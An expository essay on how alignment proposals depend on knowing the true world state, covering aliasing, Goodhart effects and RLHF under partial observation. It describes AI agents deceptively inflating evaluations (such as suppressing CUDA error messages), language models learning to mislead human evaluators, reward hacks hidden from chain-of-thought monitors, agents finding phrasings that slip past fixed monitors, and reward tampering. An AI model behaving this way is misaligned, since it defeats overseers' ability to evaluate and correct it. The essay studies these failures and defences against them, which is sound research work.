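# How AI alignment proposals depend on knowing the true state of the world

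## What it means to have access to the true state

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Much of its theory consists of rules that refer to conditions in the world, such as rewarding a robot when the room is clean, penalizing it when it breaks an object, or having it stop when someone presses a button. Such a rule takes the condition as given, but in a working system some person or component has to infer it from camera images, log files or the AI's own answers, and can get it wrong.

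The usual example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The obvious fix is to penalize the robot for breaking the vase, but that works only if something can detect whether the vase is broken.

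### Decision processes with full and partial observation

Most of these proposals are built mathematically on the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s) for being in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less, and J(π) is the expected return of policy π. For a household robot, the true state s includes where the box is, whether the vase is standing, whether it has a crack at the back, and everything else that affects whether the outcome is good.

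This definition gives the policy and the reward s as an error-free input, without explaining how anyone comes to know it. *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) describes a common simplifying assumption in AI that a sensory system, often unmodeled, gives the decision-maker a complete description of the outside world.

The partially observable version of the process drops that assumption for the agent and adds a set of observations and a probability P(o | s) of receiving observation o in state s. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must find a toy in a cluttered room using only the camera on its wrist. The state includes the toy's location, and the observation is the camera view. The best policy generally depends on the whole history of observations and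 actions, because what the camera showed ten seconds ago is still evidence about where the toy can be. It can also help to move the camera just to gather information.

A standard way to act under these conditions is to keep a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and update it with every new observation. Robots that work from images make this update using a state estimator, a learned component that guesses the state, or some feature of it, from sensor data. The estimator in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) takes a camera image and returns a probability for each value of the visible part of the state, such as the colour of a traffic light.

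In principle, one can replace R(s) with the reward expected under the belief. Amodei and colleagues note that there is always some reward function over actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective, but that it is often prohibitively hard to use. The equivalence also requires the correct P(o | s), which is in doubt when the estimator is learned.

### Three parties who may read the state

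In the textbook version, only the agent has a limited view of the state. Alignment proposals involve at least two more parties: an overseer, who trains the agent, rewards it or can stop it, and a tester, who scores it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that whether something is "observable" or "latent" (hidden, so it can only be inferred) depends on the party. They add that formal models often leave the developers implicit, although developers also see only part of the environment. In their example, a drone streams data from its camera and its LiDAR, a laser range-finder, to a human. Both receive the same data, but the human cannot interpret the LiDAR points, so the drone may have a far better idea of the shapes around it. Access to the true state therefore depends partly on what a party can infer from the data it receives.

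Research setups differ in which of these parties can see more. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the policy see the full state, while the human who compares its behaviour gets only observations. Hu and colleagues instead give extra sensors, such as object detectors, to the component that judges the robot's actions during training, and the robot has to act without them at deployment. It is fair to assume that the trainer knows more than the agent in this setup, because the researchers supplied the extra sensors. Lang and colleagues' setup is more worrying for alignment, since the agent can know things its judge does not, but an agent that knows less can also cause harm, as when a robot breaks a vase it cannot see.

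A paper with "partially observable" in its title may not model what the overseer observes. As Amodei and colleagues noted, most reinforcement learning systems treat the reward as something the agent directly experiences, even when it perceives everything else through imperfect sensors.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that anything a judge computes from its perceptions must be the same for any two inputs it cannot tell apart. For example, a tester who scores the household robot from a photograph of the front of the vase will give the same mark whether or not there is a crack at the back. The mark gives no warning of this, because a pass from an evaluator that is too coarse for the task looks just like a pass from an adequate one.

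### Four ways for an estimate to fail

Noise is the mildest obstacle to knowing the true state, because more data of the same kind corrects it. Suppose glare makes a classifier that looks at single camera frames mistake an intact vase for a broken one, or the reverse, in one frame out of ten. If the mistakes are independent, a majority vote over nine frames is wrong less than once in a thousand times.

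Collecting more frames from the same camera does not resolve aliasing, where two states that differ in value produce the same observation or the same learned code. Whitehead and Ballard introduced the term "perceptual aliasing" for internal representations that confuse different states of the world. If a vase has a crack that faces away from the camera, the thousandth frame is as uninformative as the first. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) uses the triangle inequality to derive a lower bound on the resulting error. When two cases share a representation, any deterministic estimate must miss the value of at least one of them by at least half the gap between the two values. If an intact vase is worth 0 and a cracked one −10, any single number the estimator assigns to the image will be off by at least 5 in one of the two cases.

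Aliasing does not always lead to bad behaviour. A theorem in *Global Coherence* (2026) shows that a policy that always acts validly exists if and only if, for each observation, at least one action is valid in every state that could have produced it. For example, a robot that stays well away from the table does not need to know about the crack. Where no such action exists, a policy that relies only on the current observation cannot act validly in all of those states. Current robots do meet such cases. *IntentVLA* (2026) introduces a benchmark of manipulation tasks in which nearly identical camera views call for different next moves. Memory can help in those tasks because the recent history contains the missing information, but it cannot reveal a crack that was never in view.

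The AI's own choices can also select for the error or cause it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates noise, selection and intervention as ways in which a measure stops tracking a goal once someone optimises for it. In its example of selection, a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limits, so a relationship between readings and damage learned in mild weather fails in extreme wind. Intervention occurs when a builder relies on a model of wind speeds and then puts up so many windmills that the wind changes. In the house, a planner that searches thousands of routes for a high camera score will tend to favour routes on which the vase falls outside the frame, which is selection because nothing has touched the camera. A robot that turns the vase's cracked side to the wall has caused the error. So has the cleaning robot described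 by Amodei and colleagues, which is rewarded for seeing no messes and so closes its eyes or covers a mess with something it cannot see through. Tampering, where the AI changes the link between the world and the signal by which it is judged, is another way of causing the error and has its own formal literature.

Errors of this kind are hard to measure in advance. One can estimate noise on a sample of ordinary situations, but the errors that a policy selects depend on the situations it reaches, and a new policy reaches different ones.

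Finally, there is ontology mismatch, in which the variables in the AI's model of the world do not correspond to the ones people care about. A robot might track shapes, masses and positions but have no variable for the fact that the owner's mother made a particular vase. If it breaks the vase and replaces it with an identical one, its model registers no loss. A sharper camera would not help, because the model would still lack that variable. What counts as change also depends on the choice of variables. Amodei and colleagues remark that, depending on the representation, a spinning fan could count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. The same difficulty arises when Lang and colleagues consider letting the human question the AI about the state, since someone would have to translate from the AI's ontology into a human one.

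### Why average accuracy is the wrong thing to ask for

Write J_obs(π) for the observed return, which is how good the results of policy π look to the overseer. The evaluation error is the difference, Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π), as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, define it. Let π_obs be a policy that maximises observed return and π_best one that maximises true return. Since π_obs looks at least as good as every other policy, it looks at least as good as π_best:

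```
J(π_obs) + Δ(π_obs)  ≥  J(π_best) + Δ(π_best)
J(π_best) − J(π_obs)  ≤  Δ(π_obs) − Δ(π_best)
```

The second line rearranges the first. The left side is the true return lost by choosing the policy that evaluates best instead of the one that is best. The right side is how much more the evaluation overestimates the chosen policy's return than the best policy's. Li and colleagues state this inequality and credit it to Lang and colleagues, who use the same quantities in a theorem about training from human feedback.

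The expression involves only two policies, the one the overseer rates highest and the one that is actually best. An estimator that overrates every policy by 100 does no harm, since the two errors cancel. An estimator that is right about nearly every policy can still do great harm if one of its few mistakes is about the policy it rates highest. The loss can come from overrating a bad policy or underrating the best one. For example, the overseer may underrate a robot that puts a vase away in a cupboard before starting work, because the camera shows an empty table.

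Suppose a planner chooses among 1,000 plans using a measurement that is correct for 990 of them, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The other ten score +2 but are worth −5, so each has an error of 7. The mean error is only 0.07, and most people would call the measurement excellent. But the planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is one of the ten, so the error on the chosen plan is 7. If the best plan is worth 1, the loss is 6, within the inequality's limit of 7 − 0. Choosing a plan at random would do better, with an average value of about 0.45 if the 990 values are spread evenly.

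Checking a sample does not reliably expose the problem. An auditor who examines 50 plans at random will miss all ten bad ones about 60% of the time. Stronger search also makes the problem worse. A weak planner that considers only 20 random plans has an 18% chance of finding at least one of the ten, while a stronger one that considers 200 has an 89% chance.

The bad plans in the example were put in by hand, but selection can lead to disappointment without them. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their illustration, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all truly worth 0 and the estimates carry noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85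 too high on average. With a thousand such options, it would be about 3.2 too high. Picking the wrong option does no harm here, since all are equally good, but anyone who reported the winning estimate as the benefit achieved would be badly wrong. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, collected 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* and found that all but two relied on an evaluation method with this flaw.

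The harm from strong optimisation depends on how extreme the error can be and how it relates to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, pushing the measure up without limit also pushes the goal up, even as the correlation between the measure and the goal fades. They also construct a case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge values are rare but not negligible, and large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. In that case, pushing the measure up drives the goal towards its minimum. The ten bad plans resemble this second case.

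*Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) gives a standard guarantee: if the estimated value of every available plan is off by at most ε, the plan that scores highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The same paper warns against inferring this bound from an average validation error. In the 1,000-plan example, ε is 7, a hundred times the mean error. Consistent with this warning, experiments in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak correlation between the accuracy of a reward model, a learned component that scores an AI's outputs, and the quality of the policy trained on it. Reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. Some of that variation may not come from ranking errors, since *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that even a reward model that ranks outputs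 perfectly can train a policy slowly if its scores are too close together.

### Questions to put to a proposal

An alignment proposal that mentions the state of the world owes an answer to four questions.

1. Where does the state enter? It may be in the reward, in a penalty, in the condition for shutting down, or only in the score that a tester computes afterwards.
2. Who reads it there: the agent, the overseer or the tester? A proposal can be careful about what the agent sees and still hand the overseer the truth for free.
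3. What would replace that reading in a working system, and which of the four failures would the replacement suffer from? A second camera helps against the hidden crack and does nothing for the mother's vase.
4. Would anyone notice a wrong reading? The owner who picks the vase up next week will find the crack. If the robot has swapped in a perfect copy, perhaps nobody ever will.

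## Reward models trained on what people can see

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude on goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare examples of the AI's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the AI then trains to score well with the reward model. The standard mathematics of RLHF assumes that these people see the true state, meaning everything that happened in the examples they compare.

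### From comparisons to a policy

Take an assistant that installs software. Write τ for a trajectory, the whole sequence of states the assistant passes through, and G(τ) for its return. A person looks at two trajectories, τ and τ′, and picks the better one. The usual model of that choice is the Boltzmann formula:

```
P(τ preferred to τ′)  =  σ( β · (G(τ) − G(τ′)) ),     σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

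The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better trajectory. With β = 1, they choose correctly 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3.

The developer then fits a reward model, which assigns a reward to each state, so that the formula reproduces the recorded choices as closely as possible. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return according to the fitted rewards.

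If people see the full trajectories and supply unlimited comparisons, their choices determine G up to a constant. This is because each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so one can calculate the differences from the probabilities. The constant adds the same amount to every trajectory, so it never changes which policy is best. Lang and colleagues take this result from Skalse and colleagues (2023) and ask what happens to it when people see only part of the trajectory.

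### Judging from a log

Suppose the person reads only a log. Let o stand for everything they see of a trajectory, and let B(τ | o) be the probability they assign to trajectory τ after seeing o. These beliefs form a matrix B, with a row for each possible observation and a column for each trajectory. Multiplying it by G gives the return the person expects:

```
(B·G)(o)  =  sum over τ of  B(τ | o) · G(τ)
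```

The person now chooses by the Boltzmann formula with these expected returns in place of the true ones. The fitting procedure, however, still treats each choice as a verdict on the trajectories themselves. If a trajectory always produces the same observation, written o(τ), then with unlimited data the procedure arrives at the return that τ appears to have:

```
G_obs(τ)  =  (B·G)(o(τ))
```

A policy's observed return J_obs is the average of G_obs over the trajectories it produces, so RLHF selects a policy that maximises J_obs. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation, a popular variant that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, also selects a policy that maximises J_obs.

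The formula assumes that evaluators choose more consistently than real people do. An ideal reasoner who knew both the environment and the exact policy would give correct feedback on average, even without observing anything, because they could calculate the policy's expected return. Real evaluators don't know the policy, and training keeps changing it, while in the model their beliefs about what a given log means stay the same.

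### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues separate the two directions in which the evaluator can be wrong about a trajectory:

```
overestimation    E⁺(τ)  =  max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ))
underestimation   E⁻(τ)  =  max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ))
```

Averaging these over a policy's trajectories gives E⁺(π) and E⁻(π). A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to some reference policy, if its average overestimation and observed return are both higher. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation and true return are both lower, so that correcting the evaluator's pessimism was not worth the loss in true return. The paper's example is a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it proving how much work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

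The main theorem compares a policy π* that maximises true return but not observed return with a policy π_obs that maximises observed return but not true return. If observations are deterministic, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to π*.

The proof starts from the fact that π_obs has a higher observed return than π* but a lower true return. Its evaluation error, J_obs − J, must therefore be larger. Evaluation error equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so it can be larger only if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower. Given the higher observed return and lower true return, an increase in overestimation is deceptive inflation, and a decrease in underestimation is overjustification.

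The theorem does not apply if a policy that looks best is also truly best, and it does not quantify the harm. Lang and colleagues also use "deceptive" in a weaker sense than the word might suggest, borrowing a definition of deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A policy can meet their formal condition without representing the evaluator at all, because training kept whatever behavior earned approval.

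### Hiding an error message

The paper's central example has few enough outcomes to work through by hand. An agent must install the drivers for an Nvidia chip and then CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running general computations on the chip. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, run the CUDA installation command normally, or run it with `2>/dev/null`, which discards error messages. Installing the drivers is worth 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. A concealed failure subtracts a further r, because the person dislikes it more than an open one.

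If CUDA fails with the errors suppressed, the log shows only that the drivers installed correctly, just as it would if the agent had stopped after installing them. Let p_H be the probability that the evaluator assigns to a concealed failure after seeing such a log. The returns below are for r = 1 and p_H = 0.5.

| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Observed return |
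|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed, with either command | success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, normal command | error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, errors suppressed | nothing | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped | nothing | 1 | −2 |

The last two rows are a case of aliasing, so the evaluator can only assign both rows the average of −5 and 1. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the normal command has a true and observed return of 3.5. Suppressing errors has a true return of 3 but an observed return of 4.5. RLHF therefore picks suppression, which is deceptive inflation with an average overestimation of 1.5.

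How suspicious would the evaluator have to be to prevent this? The two commands differ only when the installation fails. An open failure looks worth −4, and a silent log looks worth 1 − p_H(5 + r). Suppression therefore wins when

```
1 − p_H · (5 + r)  >  −4,     that is, when     p_H  <  5 / (5 + r)
```

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so the evaluator must be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure before training stops favouring concealment. If the evaluator dislikes concealment enough to set r = 20, the threshold drops to 20%. Lang and colleagues ran the learning procedure over a range of values for p_H and r, and the policy switched exactly where the formula predicts.

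A suspicious evaluator can also cause problems. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. The agent should stop, for a return of 1, because an attempt returns −2.5 on average. But when the agent stops, an evaluator with p_H = 0.9 values its silent log at −4.4, which is lower than the −2.5 for an open attempt. Training therefore leads to overjustification, where the agent shows that it isn't hiding an attempt by openly making one that will probably fail.

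When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, RLHF never selects stopping, whatever the value of p_H. The suppressed command either leaves the same log as stopping or produces a visible success, so it always looks better.

In a second example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python library whose installation leaves no message when it succeeds. A "verbose" option would prove the success, but the person would prefer not to read the long log. If the evaluator trusts silent logs, the agent skips the installation and still gets credit for it. With even odds of success and a penalty of 1 for the long log, the agent does this when the evaluator gives a quiet success more than a 30% chance. Below 30%, it installs with the verbose option. The quiet installation is the best choice, but RLHF never selects it, whether or not the evaluator trusts silent logs, because it looks the same as skipping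 when it succeeds and worse when it fails.

### What remains unknown when beliefs are known

One cause of these failures is that the fitting procedure uses the wrong model of the person. If developers knew the belief matrix B, they could put it into the choice formula and look for returns that explain the choices of someone who sees only logs. Lang and colleagues work out how much of the true returns this would recover.

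Suppose we add some function G′ to the true return. If the person's expectation of G′ is zero for every observation they might receive, their choices stay exactly the same. Linear algebra calls the set of all such functions the kernel of B, written ker B. Not every function of trajectories can be a return, however, because a return has to be a sum of rewards for individual states. Let Γ be the matrix that turns state rewards into returns, and im Γ, its image, the set of all returns it can produce. What unlimited feedback leaves undetermined, apart from a constant, is then the overlap:

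```
ambiguity  =  ker B ∩ im Γ
```

If the overlap contains only zero, the feedback determines the return just as it does with full observation.

In the CUDA example, the evaluator's feedback is compatible with more than one reward function. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without error suppression, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two successes. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, adding 100 to the reward for success with suppression and subtracting 100 from the reward for success without it changes none of those choices. An agent trained on the altered rewards will suppress errors, and more data of the same kind could not rule those rewards out. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which some returns compatible with the feedback lead to worse policies than ignoring the problem and maximising J_obs.

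The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The evaluator confuses only two trajectories, a quiet success and stopping early. The value of stopping early can be worked out because the rewards of its states can be inferred from other trajectories, which the evaluator sees correctly. The average for the silent log then gives the value of the quiet success. Whether aliasing leaves rewards ambiguous therefore depends on whether the same rewards also appear in trajectories the evaluator can tell apart.

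Nobody will know B exactly, so it matters how far a small mistake in it can spread. Lang and colleagues prove a bound for the case without ambiguity. If the assumed matrix differs from B by at most a sufficiently small ρ, the inferred return G̃ satisfies

```
‖G̃ − G‖  ≤  ρ · ‖G‖ · Q( ‖(B_Γᵀ B_Γ)⁻¹‖, ‖B_Γ‖ )
```

where B_Γ is B restricted to im Γ and Q is a polynomial of degree 5. The error shrinks in proportion to ρ, which is encouraging. But the first quantity inside Q becomes very large when two quite different returns look almost the same to the evaluator. In a nearly ambiguous problem, then, ρ would have to be tiny for the bound to be of any use.

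Lang and colleagues also tested the correction in four settings, two for each example. The learner received the exact choice probabilities of a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF found the optimal policy in none of the settings, while the version that accounted for partial observation found it in three. Ambiguity remained in both CUDA settings. The corrected version failed in one of them, and they attributed its success in the other to luck. The theory had predicted success only in the two NumPy settings. All four settings have a handful of states and a fully specified evaluator, whereas people don't hold probabilities over every state a computer could be in.

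### Evidence from language models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training pushes language models the same way. They used models of about seven billion parameters, which are very small by today's standards, and compared each model before and after RLHF on two tasks for which they had the correct answers.

For question answering, the model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. Each comparison used 250 questions, and the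 evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for question answering, one trained on human judgments of the same task and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too little human data to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They had seen in a pilot study that evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

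| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

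Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up wrong more than half the time. The last column counts only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise.

This fits the definition of deceptive inflation if the reference policy is the model before training. When every output is either right or wrong, the share of outputs that are wrong but approved is half of (evaluator error rate + approval rate − correctness rate). In programming, evaluator error and approval both rose by about 14 points while correctness hardly changed, so the share of wrong but approved outputs also rose by about 14 points.

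The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers and built consistent arguments around subtle fallacies. In programming, they wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others. Wen and colleagues then tested these models with a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations. It did no better than chance, though it had been nearly perfect at detecting models that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

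The evaluators could see the whole passage and run the program, but they lacked the time or skill to work out the relevant fact. This makes the result broader in one way than the installation example, where the log was missing lines, because showing people more would not obviously have helped. It also means the numbers depend on the time limits. The correct answers on the reading task came from three to five people without a time limit, so the "truth" in this study is partly what readers with more time concluded.

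A more recent case involves training on the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer, which developers read for signs of misbehaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of this training in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The estimate comes from a small run that was not part of any production model.

Over the run, terms related to hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. This would have looked like progress to a developer who watched only the reasoning, but features of the solutions that go along with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones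 fell by only about a tenth.

In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. But misleading reasoning may also have other sources. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with a KL penalty (a common term that keeps a model close to its starting point) learned to hack while their reasoning described a real attempt at the problem.

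A model's written reasoning is evidence about what the model is doing, and training on that reasoning changes the evidence more directly than the behaviour. Google could see the difference only because it also examined the solutions. Those checks look for recognisable features of hacking, so none of these figures would include a hack that left neither a comment nor a familiar pattern.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

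One way to handle feedback based on false beliefs is to work out what the evaluator believed and interpret the feedback accordingly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea mathematically. It starts from an old experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. People judging by video sometimes approved when the hand was merely between the camera and the ball. If the developers had known that these people believed the hand was holding the ball, they could have counted the approval as evidence that grasping is good, instead of rewarding the hand's position.

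Lang and Forré replace beliefs about whole trajectories with beliefs about features, such as "the ball is in the hand". Each trajectory truly has each feature to some degree, which they write λ(τ). After seeing o, the evaluator believes that the features are present to degrees ε(o). The evaluator attaches a value to each feature, and these values form a list R. Then

```
true return       G(τ)   =  sum over features of  λ(τ) · R
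feedback on o     G_O(o)  =  sum over features of  ε(o) · R
```

The task is to recover R from the feedback and then compute the true return with λ. This can work even if the evaluator is badly wrong about what happened, as long as the developers know how the evaluator is wrong and the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. Suppose there are two features, a firm grasp and a smooth movement, and the evaluator believes that every video shows either both or neither. The developers can then learn only the combined value of the two from the feedback. If the evaluator believes that one additional video shows smooth movement without a grasp, the developers can work out both values. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no ambiguity of this kind remains. This holds if the evaluator's beliefs, combined in suitable proportions, can reproduce every combination of features possible in the environment.

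This is a more plausible picture of a person than one in which they assign a probability to every sequence of machine states. But it requires the developers to know three things: which features the person cares about, what the person believes after each observation, and λ, the degree to which each feature is truly present. λ is a measurement of the true state, which now has to come from a source other than the person.

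Lang and Forré accept that an exact model of the person is unattainable, so they require only a model that *covers* the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of return and feedback that the true one allows. If this substitute is also complete, it recovers the right return. Coverage holds if a linear map translates the substitute's features into the person's features in a way that agrees with the person's beliefs about each observation. They tentatively propose building the substitute from the internal representations of a large AI model, because researchers have already found linear maps from such representations to concepts people recognise.

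The paper is theoretical and does not test the proposal. The hard part would be knowing that coverage holds. A large model may well represent everything the evaluator has in mind, but the translation has to be right for the observations that fool the evaluator, and reliable data on those is the hardest to collect. The proposal would also have to extract what the AI represents about the true trajectory, and querying a model for this information has its own problems.

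### A monitor that reads the whole record

The other reply adds a monitor rather than addressing the evaluator's beliefs. In the game that Li and colleagues proposed in November 2026, an agent carries out a task and receives a reward based on what the evaluator sees. The monitor, a language model, reads the full trajectory and writes a critique that either exposes deception or reports none. A verifier scores the critique +c for exposing real deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for anything else, including a false accusation. The monitor trains to raise this score. The agent trains on its observed reward minus λ times the score, where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

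Li and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which the monitor responds optimally to every possible trajectory and the agent responds optimally to that monitor. Every finite version of the game has such an equilibrium. In any of these equilibria, the monitor reports correctly and the agent does not deceive if three conditions hold: the verifier makes no mistakes, at least one policy with the highest true return is honest, and the expected penalty on every dishonest policy exceeds what that policy gains from evaluation error.

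The analysis then allows the verifier to make mistakes. Let ε be the largest amount by which its expected score for any critique can differ from the correct score. The honest outcome still holds if ε < c/2 and the penalty meets an adjusted condition. The bound is c/2 because errors can affect two scores at once. When the agent was honest, the correct report should earn 0 and a false accusation −c. If errors move both scores towards each other by ε, the gap shrinks from c to c − 2ε, and the monitor still prefers the correct report only while that gap is positive.

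Li and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with models of four and eight billion parameters. In the role-play task the agent has a bad motive or a past mistake to admit or conceal. In the search and shopping tasks it has access to tools it must not use, and in the search task the forbidden tool gives it the correct answers. The agents began from versions that ordinary reinforcement learning had already made deceptive. These are the results for the eight-billion-parameter agent:

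| Training | Deception in role-play | Search success without the forbidden tool | Shopping success without the restricted tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives verdicts | 80.1% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| The game, but with an untrained monitor | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| The full game | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |
| The full game, with a weaker monitor | 5.6% | 47.8% | 85.2% |

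Ordinary training drove use of the forbidden search tool to 100%, and the full game brought it to zero. The smaller agents followed a similar pattern. With fixed monitors, deception first fell and then rose again, because the agent eventually found a phrasing that got past the monitor and training reinforced it. A monitor that keeps learning can adapt. Encouragingly, a monitor of three billion parameters could keep up with a stronger agent.

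The role-play figures are less certain than the others because the deception labels came from another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and differed from human labels on 6.7% of a sample. A measured deception rate of 7% could therefore reflect a true rate of zero, or one somewhat above 7%.

The theorem's condition on the verifier is also harder to check than the paper's experiments might suggest, because ε is a maximum over every possible trajectory, observation and critique. To show that their verifiers meet the condition, Li and colleagues measure how often each one rejects valid critiques and how often it approves invalid ones. Their estimate of ε/c is twice the larger of these two rates. For the best verifier, which rejects 8.8% of valid critiques, the estimate is 0.18, well under 0.5. For the weakest, it is 0.485.

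But these are averages over the critiques that came up. A verifier that rejected 8.8% of valid critiques at random would meet the condition, but one that always rejected the same rare kind could have the same average and deviate by 2c on that kind, four times the limit. Training would favor behavior that draws this kind of critique, because the verifier would always reject those critiques. The average is still useful, since the verifiers with very high error rates did fail in practice. When Li and colleagues removed a check that the monitor's quotations appeared in the record, the verifier approved half of the invalid critiques and the agent went back to using the forbidden tool almost every time.

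The game also assumes that the monitor reads the full trajectory, which is fair if all of the agent's actions pass through a log it cannot edit. In the CUDA example, the monitor could then detect the suppression, because the command that suppresses the errors is in the record even though the errors are not. But reading the full trajectory would not help if CUDA reported a successful installation and then crashed on first use. The quotation check confirms that a line is in the record, and no one in the game compares the record with the state of the machine.

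## When the AI can alter its own feedback

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm treats every number that arrives through its reward channel as the true reward. This is safe in computer chess, where no move on the board can affect the program that keeps score. In a house or an office, the AI's actions can affect the sensors, people and computers that produce its reward. An AI that tampers changes how the state of the world determines its reward, whereas in deceptive inflation it exploits an evaluator whose way of interpreting the evidence stays fixed.

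### True and observed reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) treat an AI altering its own feedback as one case of a broader problem, in which the reward an agent observes differs from the true one. One of their examples is a boat-racing program that repeatedly circled a lagoon hitting the same targets, which scored about 20% more than winning the race. Another is an imaginary household robot that stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum.

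Their corrupt-reward decision process adds a corruption function C to the ordinary Markov decision process. C takes the state and the true reward and returns the reward that the agent observes:

```
R_obs(s)  =  C(s, R(s)),     with all rewards between 0 and 1
```

C returns 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward is, and returns the true reward in any state with a working sensor. The agent knows neither R nor C. Everitt and colleagues measure its performance by regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for the world it is in would. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all the worlds it might be in.

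Their no-free-lunch theorem covers the case where R and C could be any functions at all. Every policy then has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image:

```
R⁻(s)  =  1 − R(s)          C⁻(s, x)  =  C(s, 1 − x)

C⁻(s, R⁻(s))  =  C(s, 1 − (1 − R(s)))  =  C(s, R(s))
```

The last line shows that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. But the true rewards of the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so an agent that averages 0.9 in one world averages 0.1 in the other. For the household robot, more reward data cannot show whether the shower has a faulty sensor, or the shower is really valuable and the reward for baking cakes is faulty.

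Although nobody expects real sensors to fail in every conceivable way, the theorem means that any method for coping with corrupt rewards depends on some assumption about how the observed reward relates to the true one. We can ask of each method what that assumption is.

### What richer feedback and random choice restore

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can do almost as badly as possible even if it treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward, instead of as the thing to maximise. Their proof makes the natural assumption that at most q states are corrupt, and it holds even in an easy environment where the agent can reach any state, stay there, and find plenty of reward.

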